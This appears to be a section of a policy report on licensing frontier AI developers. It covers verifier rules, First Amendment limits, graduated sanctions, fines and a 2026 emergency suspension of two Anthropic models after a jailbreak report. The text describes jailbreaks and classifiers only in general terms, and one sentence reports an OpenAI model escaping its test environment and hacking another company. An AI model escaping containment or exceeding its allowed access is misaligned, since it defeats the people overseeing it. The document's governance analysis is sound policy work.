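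The FRONTIER Act does not specify what happens to a developer whose verifier loses its licence. The developer must retain a licensed verifier for "ongoing assessment", and the penalty for failing to do so is up to $1 million a day. On a strict reading, the developer would be in breach from the day of the revocation, through no fault of its own. The Attorney General need not sue, and a court could set a low penalty, but the bill gives the developer no fixed period to find a replacement. It does allow for a shortage of verifiers at the start, since the duty to hire one begins a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first verifier able to take on a client. If only a few verifiers enter the market, two or three of the largest developers might share one and lose it on the same day if its licence is revoked.

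The bill also does not specify whether the disgraced verifier's earlier reports would still count. The Under Secretary could order a new assessment to check them. A short addition could settle both points, for example by giving the developer 60 days to hire another verifier and requiring that verifier to review its predecessor's latest report.

The developer's models would keep running whatever happened to the verifier. The commerce secretary could stop a model only by using the bill's separate power to issue emergency orders.

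### An example with four models

Suppose a developer offers three models, A, B and C, to the public and uses a fourth, D, only inside the company. Tests then show that B will help users break into hospital networks.

If the developer holds a single company licence for everything it does, suspending the licence stops all four models. The customers of A and C lose their service although nobody has found anything wrong with those models, and the developer loses the income that pays the engineers who could repair B. An authority that foresees these effects may wait too long to act. If the law allowed partial suspensions, the authority could suspend only B, but it would then be treating the company licence as a set of model licences.

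If each model has its own licence, the authority can suspend model B's licence without affecting the others. This works well when only B has the fault. But if the developer built D from B, D may have the same fault, and the authority will have to make a second case against it. If the problem is that managers hid the test results, suspending B's licence leaves the same managers in charge of A, C and D.

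The result also depends on when a model first needs a licence. If D had been the unsafe model, a licence required only for release would not have helped.

These difficulties suggest licensing both the company and the model, as aviation does. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) offers the Federal Aviation Administration as one pattern for approving AI models. The agency certifies an aircraft's design and separately certifies the manufacturer to produce copies of it. Under an AI law, the company licence could likewise cover conduct, such as security, honest reporting and access for inspectors, and the model licence could cover what each model can do. If even internal use required a model licence, the authority could suspend D as easily as B. Having two licences would mean more paperwork and some arguments over whether a fault belongs to the company or the model.

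Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer in the example would have no licence that could be suspended or revoked. If its verifier decided that an earlier favourable finding about the developer's precautions no longer held, the verifier would have seven days to report this to the developer and the Under Secretary. The developer would then have seven days to describe its corrections, and the verifier another seven to give an opinion on them. None of these steps would take B offline. If the verifier thought the danger was imminent, it would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

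### The First Amendment objection

In the United States, a law that licenses models may conflict with the First Amendment, which forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop people from speaking instead of punishing them afterwards. Requiring a licence to publish is a standard example. If releasing a model is a form of speech, suspending a release licence resembles ordering a publisher to stop printing.

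Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, argues that a language model's weights represent a huge body of human speech, which people selected and arranged with some care. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would produce very different results from one trained on MSNBC. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that presenting a curated collection of other people's speech is itself expressive, and Paradis sees no principled reason to treat a model differently. He concludes that laws aimed at the size, development or distribution of language models should face strict scrutiny. Few laws pass this test, which requires the government to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

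Another argument relies on the rights of people who read a model's output. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, cites Supreme Court decisions on the right to receive information and argues that this right covers ideas from any source, including a machine.

Three law professors, Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, called the First Amendment objection "quite weak" when critics raised it against a Californian safety bill. In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, they reply that no human writes a model's weights or can read them, and that developers design models to produce almost any statement, including ones that neither the developer nor the user believes. They regard a model as a tool for expression, which gets weaker protection than speech. Courts would then usually apply intermediate scrutiny, under which a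 restriction must serve a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing speech and go no further than that interest requires. They compare a safety rule to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it stops protesters from burning effigies.

Paradis answers that a digital photograph is also unreadable until software decodes it, yet nobody doubts that photographs are expressive. That is a fair reply on readability, but it does less to show that a law aimed at help with hacking regulates expression. Paradis also accepts that lawmakers could regulate hazardous uses and that a law can sometimes survive strict scrutiny where national security is at stake. The two sides are therefore closer on a narrow safety licence than their papers' titles suggest.

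Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, and text that people produce with models, but probably not the weights. They expect licensing to survive even if courts protect more than this, as long as the law sets clear standards, requires prompt decisions, provides access to a court, and puts the burden on the government to justify a refusal. They consider an outright moratorium riskier, which is a problem for the pause that Sanders and Casar propose. The institute that published their work calls it a starting point on a subject outside the institute's expertise (introduction to Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*).

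Under the First Amendment, much would depend on the tests a model had to pass. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, stresses the difference between rules that favour a viewpoint, rules that single out a subject, and rules that ignore content. A rule about how securely a company stores its weights ignores content. A rule that a model must not explain how to make a biological weapon singles out a subject, so Mark and Scher think it might face strict scrutiny. They think it could survive, because in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups even in peaceful activities, without requiring proof that an attack was near.

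The Supreme Court has not ruled on whether weights or model outputs are speech. The closest pending case concerns disclosure. xAI sued over a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and in March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, the judge also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, and the company's appeal was pending in June. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require facts about a product and not to make companies take positions on contested questions. This matters for licensing because a licence would probably require developers to publish safety reports. A court could strike down that condition and leave the rest of the licence in force.

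Under present law, the First Amendment objection looks too weak to rule out licensing, but it could defeat a badly written licence. It has least force against a cluster licence because, according to Mark and Scher, the First Amendment does not cover hardware. It should also have little force against a licence for internal use, which does not restrict public access to a model. It is strongest against a release licence that leaves officials free to decide what a model may say. The Center for American Progress fears that an administration could secretly demand changes to a model's content as a condition of release, and notes that President Trump has already issued an order against "woke AI". Even Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein say that courts would rightly strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government. A licensing statute could reduce the danger by listing the capabilities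 that justify a refusal or suspension and forbidding any condition about political opinions.

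## Setting the steps between a warning and revocation

Once a legislature has decided what needs a licence, it must decide what happens when a holder breaks the conditions. Breaches can range from filing a safety report two days late to hiding a dangerous test result. If suspension and revocation were the only sanctions, the authority would have to overreact to the late report or ignore it. Most regulators can therefore use milder sanctions first, such as a warning, a fine or an order to fix a fault.

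### Responsive regulation

The best-known theory of how to arrange these measures comes from Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They wanted to settle a long dispute between people who thought companies obey only when threatened and people who thought persuasion worked better. They advised regulators to start with persuasion, punish a company that takes advantage of it, and forgive the company once it starts to cooperate. Game theorists call this strategy tit-for-tat.

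Ayres and Braithwaite drew the sanctions as a pyramid. Most enforcement happens at the base, where officials try to persuade the company to comply. If that fails, they send a warning letter, then impose a civil fine, then prosecute. The next step is a plant shutdown or temporary suspension of the licence, and the tip is permanent revocation. Each layer is narrower than the one below because a regulator should need it less often. They thought these sanctions would suit fields such as workplace safety and nursing homes, and expected other fields to need different ones.

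The most severe sanction matters even if the regulator hardly ever uses it, because a company that receives a warning letter will consider how far the regulator could go. If the worst outcome is a modest fine, a profitable breach may be worth the money, but if the company could lose its licence, it has a reason to take the letter seriously. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore expected a regulator with a severe final sanction to need severe sanctions less often. They also thought that the threat of penalties would not deter some managers. For those cases, the law needs a sanction that removes the means of doing harm, such as revocation.

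A severe sanction has this effect only if the company believes the regulator would use it. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of a regulator whose only effective power is to take a television station off the air. Doing so is politically impossible for all but extraordinary offences, so the station can safely ignore most of the regulator's demands. They saw the same problem in criminal law, where juries that think death is too harsh a sentence for rape refuse to convict, and many police officers won't arrest drunk drivers who face mandatory prison. The remedy is to add milder sanctions that officials would be willing to impose.

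An AI authority that could only suspend a company licence might end up like the television regulator. It might tolerate years of late reports before cutting off all of a developer's customers, and the developer would know this.

Starting gently also helps a regulator find things out. Braithwaite watched nursing home inspections and noticed that inspectors who acted as friendly persuaders learned more than those who acted like police. Staff gave the persuaders tips, partly because they thought it right and partly because they feared being punished themselves. Some directors of nursing took the inspector aside and asked for an order to fix a problem that head office had refused to pay for. Safety staff at an AI company who had lost an argument with their managers could use an inspector in the same way. They would probably be less willing to talk if any conversation might lead to a suspension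 and the loss of their jobs.

Ayres and Braithwaite accepted that persuasion fails when a regulator and a purely profit-seeking company meet only once, because the company gains nothing by cooperating. Frontier developers would deal with an authority for years, so this should not be a problem for reporting or security. It could be a problem for the release of a model that might cause a catastrophe, because the developer and the authority may have no further dealings after one.

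Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, raised that objection for dangerous activities in general, arguing that where the risk is potentially catastrophic, the right reaction may be to go straight to the upper levels of the pyramid. They also doubted that a regulator can easily return to milder measures, since harsh ones damage the relationship on which persuasion depends. Many companies also pay more attention to competitors than to regulators, so a developer trying to release a model before its rivals may worry more about them than about a warning letter.

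### What the tests found

The evidence for responsive regulation is mixed. A systematic review, *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020), started with more than a thousand journal articles that cite the book. Only 30 directly measured how well the approach worked. They covered 24 separate examples, 19 of which used some form of tit-for-tat. Responsive regulation did better than the alternatives in eight examples and worse in six. In the other ten, either there was no clear difference or the result depended on how officials applied the approach, how companies experienced it or what other reforms were under way.

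In one of the successful cases, local regulators in the Chinese province of Jiangsu reversed the order of the pyramid. They began by enforcing new energy-efficiency rules formally and coercively, and became more flexible once they had learned which firms were willing to comply. A new AI authority that did not yet know which developers to trust might prefer that order. The review's numbers are weak evidence either way, because half of the successes were reported without figures and many of the studies covered schemes less than five years old.

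Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020), a blog summary of the same review, describes several ways such schemes go wrong. Regulators who concentrate on escalation may pursue easy cases and avoid hard ones, where they are more likely to make mistakes. Where the rule of law is weak, companies may take a gentle start as a sign that they can manipulate the regulator. Some companies had all the systems and procedures the law required but did not use them, and close monitoring did more to correct this than the threat of punishment. This last problem could be serious in AI, because much of the White House Accord and the FRONTIER Act requires companies to have plans, teams and committees.

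Regulators may also make little use of the tit-for-tat strategy. Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, measured how firms perceived an enforcement agency's reactions during investigations and found little evidence of tit-for-tat. Where it did occur, they found a little evidence that it changed firms' behaviour and none that it changed their attitudes.

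The best support for having several steps comes from research on corporate crime. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 results from 58 studies. Neither new laws nor punishments had a significant deterrent effect on companies when used alone. Regulatory policy, which includes inspections, had a significant effect, but not in every type of study. Only combinations of measures consistently deterred both companies and the individuals in them. This is a reason to give an AI authority more than one tool, but it does not show that the authority should use them in any particular order. *What Works?* also warns that researchers define corporate crime in very different ways.

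### Speed and severity

A legislature also has to decide how quickly each step should follow the breach. The clearest evidence comes from drink-driving, because many American states, such as Ohio, can suspend a licence both soon after a failed test and after a conviction. If speed matters more than severity, the early suspension should prevent more crashes than the later one.

In *Effects of drivers' license suspension policies on alcohol-related crash involvement*, Wagenaar and Maldonado-Molina (2007) tested this in 46 states, using monthly data on fatal crashes from January 1976 to December 2002. They counted single-vehicle crashes at night, which often involve alcohol, and crashes involving drivers in three bands of blood alcohol, from just above zero to 0.15 grams per decilitre or more. They modelled each state's crashes over time separately, allowing for other major drink-driving measures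 and other influences on crashes. They then combined the states' results, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

Laws that suspended driving licences before conviction reduced drivers' involvement in alcohol-related fatal crashes by 5%, saving an estimated 800 or more lives a year. The effect was similar for light drinkers below the legal limit and extremely drunk drivers. Laws that suspended licences only after conviction had no discernible effect. Wagenaar and Maldonado-Molina concluded that the speed of a penalty seems to matter more than its severity.

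Their comparison cannot fully separate speed from certainty. A prosecutor may drop a drink-driving charge or bargain it down, whereas the motor vehicle agency needs only a failed test to suspend a licence, so an early suspension is more likely as well as quicker. The length of the suspension probably matters too. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, cites later work by Fell and Scherer, who found fewer drinking drivers in fatal crashes in states with early suspensions, especially where these lasted 91 days or longer. NHTSA also describes much of the research as dated.

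The finding applies only partly to companies. A driver decides whether to drive home in a few minutes, alone and often drunk, and may not think about a penalty several months away. A company's lawyers can take account of a penalty two years away, so delay should weaken its effect less. Drink-driving laws also apply to millions of people, most of whom never lose a licence but hear of others who did. There are too few frontier developers to repeat the 46-state study on them, and Schell-Busey and colleagues did not report on the speed of penalties.

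Another reason to act quickly against AI developers is that models go out of date so fast that a sanction imposed two years after a breach may concern a model the company no longer sells. Quick sanctions suit breaches that are easy to prove, such as a missed reporting deadline. But if the authority punished developers for weak safeguards before it had finished testing those safeguards, it would sometimes punish developers whose safeguards were adequate.

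### Precedents from California

The closest precedents for licensing a company according to what its software does come from California, where the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for driverless cars. On 2 October 2023 an unknown driver struck a pedestrian on a San Francisco crossing, and the pedestrian fell into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The California DMV (2023) described the collision in its 24 October order suspending Cruise's permit for driverless testing. It suspended the company's permit to offer driverless rides the same day.

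Both suspensions took effect immediately, and the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date. The department had decided that the cars were not safe for the public. It also found that Cruise had failed to disclose the full details of the collision, according to KQED's *California DMV pumps the brakes on Cruise driverless taxis in San Francisco*. But Cruise kept a third permit, which allowed it to test cars with a safety driver, according to CBS News' *California DMV suspends permits for Cruise driverless robotaxis*.

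The DMV went straight to suspension rather than starting with a warning letter, and Baldwin and Black's point about serious danger suggests that it was right to do so. The permit it left in place was just as important, because Cruise's engineers could keep testing the software on real roads with a human ready to take over, while the public was no longer exposed to driverless cars. An AI authority could do much the same by closing a model to customers and letting the developer keep testing it in a sealed environment.

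From May 2021 Tesla marketed its driver-assistance features as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", although cars with these features could not drive themselves. In November 2023 the DMV filed accusations over this marketing against Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California. An administrative law judge, who hears disputes between agencies and licence holders, held a hearing in July 2025 and that November proposed suspending both licences for 30 days.

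In December the department accepted the judge's findings but reduced the penalty (California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the term "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin. Tesla stopped using the term in its Californian marketing. In February the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed that the company would keep both licences. Tesla still sued to overturn the ruling, saying it unfairly portrayed the company as a fraud (heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*).

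The outcome fits Ayres and Braithwaite's theory. The DMV threatened a sanction it could plausibly have imposed, a month without sales in one state, and Tesla complied before it had to. Tesla had already relabelled the other feature "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" after the DMV filed its accusations. But the DMV took 25 months to move from accusations to a decision, and nearly five years passed between the first of the advertisements and the end of "Autopilot". That pace may be tolerable for a misleading name, but would be much too slow for a model with a dangerous capability.

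California's newer rules for driverless cars let the DMV impose partial limits on a fleet, such as capping the number of cars or restricting where they may drive, instead of suspending a permit outright. The DMV lacked this option in 2023. For a hosted AI model, an authority could limit the number of users, the kinds of customer or the tasks. For example, it could allow a model to answer questions but not to operate other software, or make its hacking abilities available only to vetted security firms. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could include such partial restrictions.

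### The European Union's steps

The EU's AI Act has a similar range of measures for general-purpose models. The European Commission can demand documents from a developer and evaluate the model. Article 93 then allows it to ask the developer to comply with the Act, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious concern about harm on a European scale. It can also ask the developer to restrict supply of the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall is meant to take back or disable what customers already have.

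Under the Act, the Commission's AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" before making any request. If the developer of one of the riskiest models offers to reduce the danger, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. This is a step between a warning and an order, and it places little burden on a cooperative company.

After hearing a developer's side, the Commission can fine it for intentionally or negligently failing to comply with a request under Article 93. The fine can be up to 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 93 does not require the Commission to try milder measures first, so in an urgent case it could begin by requesting a restriction. The Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2026. The amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems,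 which are separate from those for general-purpose models.

### Measuring fines against revenue

Whether a fine deters a company depends on how much money the company makes. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, as Fortune reported in November from a securities filing. That is about $185 million a day.

Two bills in Congress would set daily penalties. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House, has one scale of penalties for breaching routine duties and a higher one for defying an emergency order. The AI Kill Switch Act would require powerful models to have a shutdown mechanism. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July 2026, days after the news that an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked another AI company. Roll Call describes the bill's penalties in *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

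| Breach | Bill | Maximum penalty per day | Share of Anthropic's daily revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No current registration | FRONTIER Act | $10,000 | 0.005% |
| Failure to report, publish a safety plan or hire a verifier | FRONTIER Act | $1 million | 0.5% |
| No working kill switch | AI Kill Switch Act | $2 million | 1% |
| Defying an emergency order | FRONTIER Act | $10 million | 5% |
| Defying a shutdown order | AI Kill Switch Act | $20 million | 11% |

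At these rates, about five seconds of Anthropic's revenue would pay a day's penalty for not registering. The maximum penalty for reporting a serious incident 30 days late would be $30 million, or roughly four hours' revenue. The FRONTIER Act's amounts apply to each violation, so a developer that breached several duties at once could owe more.

Revenue can overstate a company's ability to pay. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, about $6 million a day, so a penalty of $10 million a day would have more than doubled the loss. But a developer deciding whether to obey an order would also consider how much money the model brings in. If one model accounted for half of Anthropic's revenue, it would bring in about $92 million a day. The company could pay $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order and still have $72 million before running costs. Even the highest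 fine in either bill might therefore not be enough to make a developer obey an order against its main product.

The FRONTIER Act backs its fines with court orders and criminal penalties. If the Attorney General shows that a developer has violated an emergency order or is about to, the court must order it to comply. Anyone who wilfully violates the order, or directs someone else to, could face a fine of up to $1 million, up to ten years in prison, or both. The threat of prison may deter an executive who would be willing to let the company pay $10 million a day.

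Fixed amounts can instead be too high for small companies. A developer can count as large under the FRONTIER Act with just over $50 million in total revenue over three years, or about $46,000 a day. For that company, a penalty of $1 million a day would be about 22 times its daily revenue. Judges could set a lower penalty, but the maximum would still give the government far more power over a newcomer than over the market leaders.

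The EU avoids this by setting its maximum fine at 3% of annual turnover, which is 11 days' revenue for a company whose revenue is steady. But the Act uses turnover from the previous financial year, so the maximum is too low for companies growing as fast as these. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. If it had earned that much in every quarter of 2025, the maximum fine in 2026 would be about $168 million, less than a single day's revenue by that autumn. A licensing law could fix this by basing the fine on revenue from the most recent quarter.

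A full suspension of Anthropic's company licence would cost it most or all of the $185 million a day, about 18 times the FRONTIER Act's highest daily fine. If the authority could only fine the company or suspend its licence, the company could afford to ignore the fine and officials might not dare to order the suspension, which is the problem Ayres and Braithwaite described. Partial limits on a model fall between the two and, unlike a fine, reduce the danger while the dispute continues.

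### A sample ladder

The table sets out one way to arrange the steps. It assumes that the law licenses both the company and each of its models.

| Step | Breach or danger that would justify it | How the developer gets out of it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning with a deadline | A first late or incomplete report that concealed no danger | Files a correct report |
| Binding promise to repair a fault | A weak safeguard that the developer admits and agrees to fix | An outside verifier confirms the repair |
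| Daily fine, set as a share of the latest quarter's revenue | A missed deadline after a warning, a broken promise or repeated late reports | Complies and pays for the days already missed |
| Limit on some uses or users of a model | A dangerous capability in one area, or misuse by one group of customers | New safeguards pass a test |
| Suspension of the model's licence | A danger that a partial limit cannot contain, or breach of such a limit | The model passes a full set of tests |
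| Suspension of the company licence | Managers who hide test results or shut out inspectors, or poor security across several models | Inspectors confirm that they have access and that the faults are gone |
| Revocation of the company licence | Repeated, deliberate deception about serious dangers, or running a model in defiance of a suspension | A new application, if the law allows one |

The authority should be free to start at any step except revocation. The warning and the fine for a late report could follow almost automatically, since quick penalties seem to work on drivers. If a model is helping people break into hospital networks, the authority should be able to skip the warning and start by letting only vetted security firms use the model's hacking abilities. It could then suspend the model's licence if tests showed that other users could get round the restriction. The company's licence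 would stay in force unless managers had known about the problem and hidden it.

The third column responds to Baldwin and Black's worry about moving back down the ladder of sanctions. If an authority can choose only between suspension and full permission, it may keep a repaired model suspended for too long, since officials will be blamed if the repair fails. With the partial limit, it could restore the security firms' access first and watch what happened before reopening the model to everyone. The authority should also publish the whole ladder before it uses any of it. Regulatory Frontlines summarises studies which found that companies often think a regulator is harsher than it intends to be, and that those who know the rules least are likely to see each escalation as a threat.

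## Ordering an emergency suspension

A system of graduated sanctions can let an authority go straight to suspension if a model is dangerous enough. The authority must then act before anyone has fully checked the facts, so it needs clearer rules for suspension than for a warning or a fine. In June 2026 the US government took two of Anthropic's models off the market in this way, using a law that Congress wrote for other purposes. Two bills from the following month would create such a power specifically for AI.

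### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting flaws in software, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, so only a small number of trusted partners could use it, for defensive work.

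Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised it with the White House. Senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*, citing Politico.

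Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic received. An official said that the government had talked to the company for hours early on Friday, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", and offered no further details. Both accounts could be true, since officials can press a company for hours without telling it what they know. In further calls after the ultimatum, Anthropic argued that other available models could do the same things, but officials were not persuaded, according to Fortune (2026).

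In the letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic to get a licence from his department before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement applied worldwide "until further notice". He threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story.

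Lutnick's order covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it closed both models to everyone that evening. Its older models stayed available. Andrew Reddie, a public policy researcher at Berkeley, suggests in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. With more time, Anthropic could perhaps have kept serving some customers whose nationality it could confirm.

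Lutnick had created a new licence requirement for an activity that was lawful without a licence the day before. Although not formally a suspension, the requirement worked as an emergency suspension of both models.

### The dispute over the danger

The government never published its evidence. The fullest account of its position came from David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Sacks wrote on X that a highly credible partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said Amodei refused and the government then reluctantly issued the order. He also said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable.

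Anthropic gave a very different account that night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said it had seen a demonstration in which Fable 5 found a few minor, known flaws. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of a model's hacking abilities. Anthropic thought that no developer could yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

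Anthropic later tested other models on the same flaws. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, also found them. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could write such code too, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic added that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

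These tests make it hard to believe that the demonstration was itself an emergency. But they come from the company with the most to gain from that conclusion, and they do not rule out the more serious risk that a jailbreak exposing something harmless could help an attacker find one that exposes something dangerous. The model behind Fable 5's safeguards was better at hacking than any other on the market. The order was reasonable if officials had evidence that an attacker was about to find a dangerous jailbreak, but outsiders cannot tell whether they did.

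Other departments did not check the reasoning beforehand either. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but they need not approve a letter that imposes a new licence requirement. Kessler denied that the decision rested on a phone call and said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that this was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

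### How the order ended

Commerce lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. His letter gave access to more than 100 American companies and government agencies, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) noted that the letter did not mention Fable 5. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

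He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, citing his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Diversion is the export-control term for a product reaching someone who should not have it. The public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

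By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests to the main model. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests than before.

Anthropic also made wider promises, most of them unrelated to the fault that Amazon found. It agreed to look for security risks in its models and address them, and to work with the government on protocols and standards for these and future models, according to Lutnick's letter as reported by Frenkel and Swanson. Anthropic's own list also includes early government access to its most advanced models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Commerce kept the right to revisit its decision, as the Mexican university UDLAP reported.

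### Is using a model remotely an export?

Export controls usually stop companies from sending sensitive goods or information abroad. They can also apply inside the United States, because releasing controlled technology to a foreigner there counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company, privately and immediately, through an "is informed" letter. It had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Extending export controls to AI models and access to them was unprecedented, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

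The main legal difficulty is that users of a hosted model get answers but never receive the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is probably not a "release" of technology under the export rules. The department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

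Commerce could answer that a foreign company can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review compares this with software supplied only as object code, the form a computer runs. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it, but giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export under the rules. Access to a model therefore does not seem to be a deemed export merely because someone could laboriously extract the technology.

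Another theory is that a model's answers can be controlled technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks detailed help with a cyber weapon might qualify. He calls the government's authority plausible but sees a problem with applying it to all remote use. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote access to controlled technology, which would hardly have been necessary if the law already covered such access. A control on the model's weights would have a stronger legal basis, but it would affect only the foreign employees who handle them.

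The regulation Commerce cited also had a narrower purpose than the department's order. It covers military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the order applied to Britons and Canadians too. Commerce also relied on a statute about emerging technologies, and on 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed the statute's interagency and public notice process (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Kessler later answered that "is informed" letters need no such review, but that does not explain why the department could skip a process set out in the statute itself.

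Together, these objections make the blanket ban look doubtful. Commerce had a better case for controlling the models' weights or particular dangerous answers, but neither would have justified barring every foreign user.

No court decided the matter. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. Its products relied on Anthropic's models, and some of its programmers were Canadians working in Canada. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the court to cancel the order, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The government lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) by Spencer Fane, Legion's law firm.

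Anthropic chose to negotiate rather than join the suit. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the sale. Other developers would often have similar reasons to avoid a court fight. An emergency suspension that lasts only a few weeks may end before any judge considers whether it was lawful.

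### No published test, reasons or end date

The government had not published a test, so other developers could not tell whether their own models would be restricted next. It reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Officials may have seen an important difference between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, but they did not say what it was.

That silence also meant outsiders could not rule out a grudge as the motive. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Former Trump adviser Dean Ball said he could not tell whether the order was aimed specifically at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).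 Outsiders could have compared the decision with a published test, though such a test would not have removed any bias among officials.

The lack of reasons made the fault harder to fix. Anthropic believed the problem was the jailbreak, but Semafor reported that the government was also worried about Mythos 5 reaching partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. A better classifier would not address that concern. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign engineers from using the models, which they might have helped to repair, and cut off Britain's AI Security Institute while it was testing them. By contrast, when California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, the company could keep testing its cars with a human at the wheel.

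Because the order had no end date, Anthropic could not wait for it to expire, and the government could demand more than a repair before lifting it. Anthropic lost money and customers every day its products were offline. Its promises about future models may be sensible, but it made them while the government was keeping two of its products offline. In July, Kessler said companies now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process in the executive order of 2 June.

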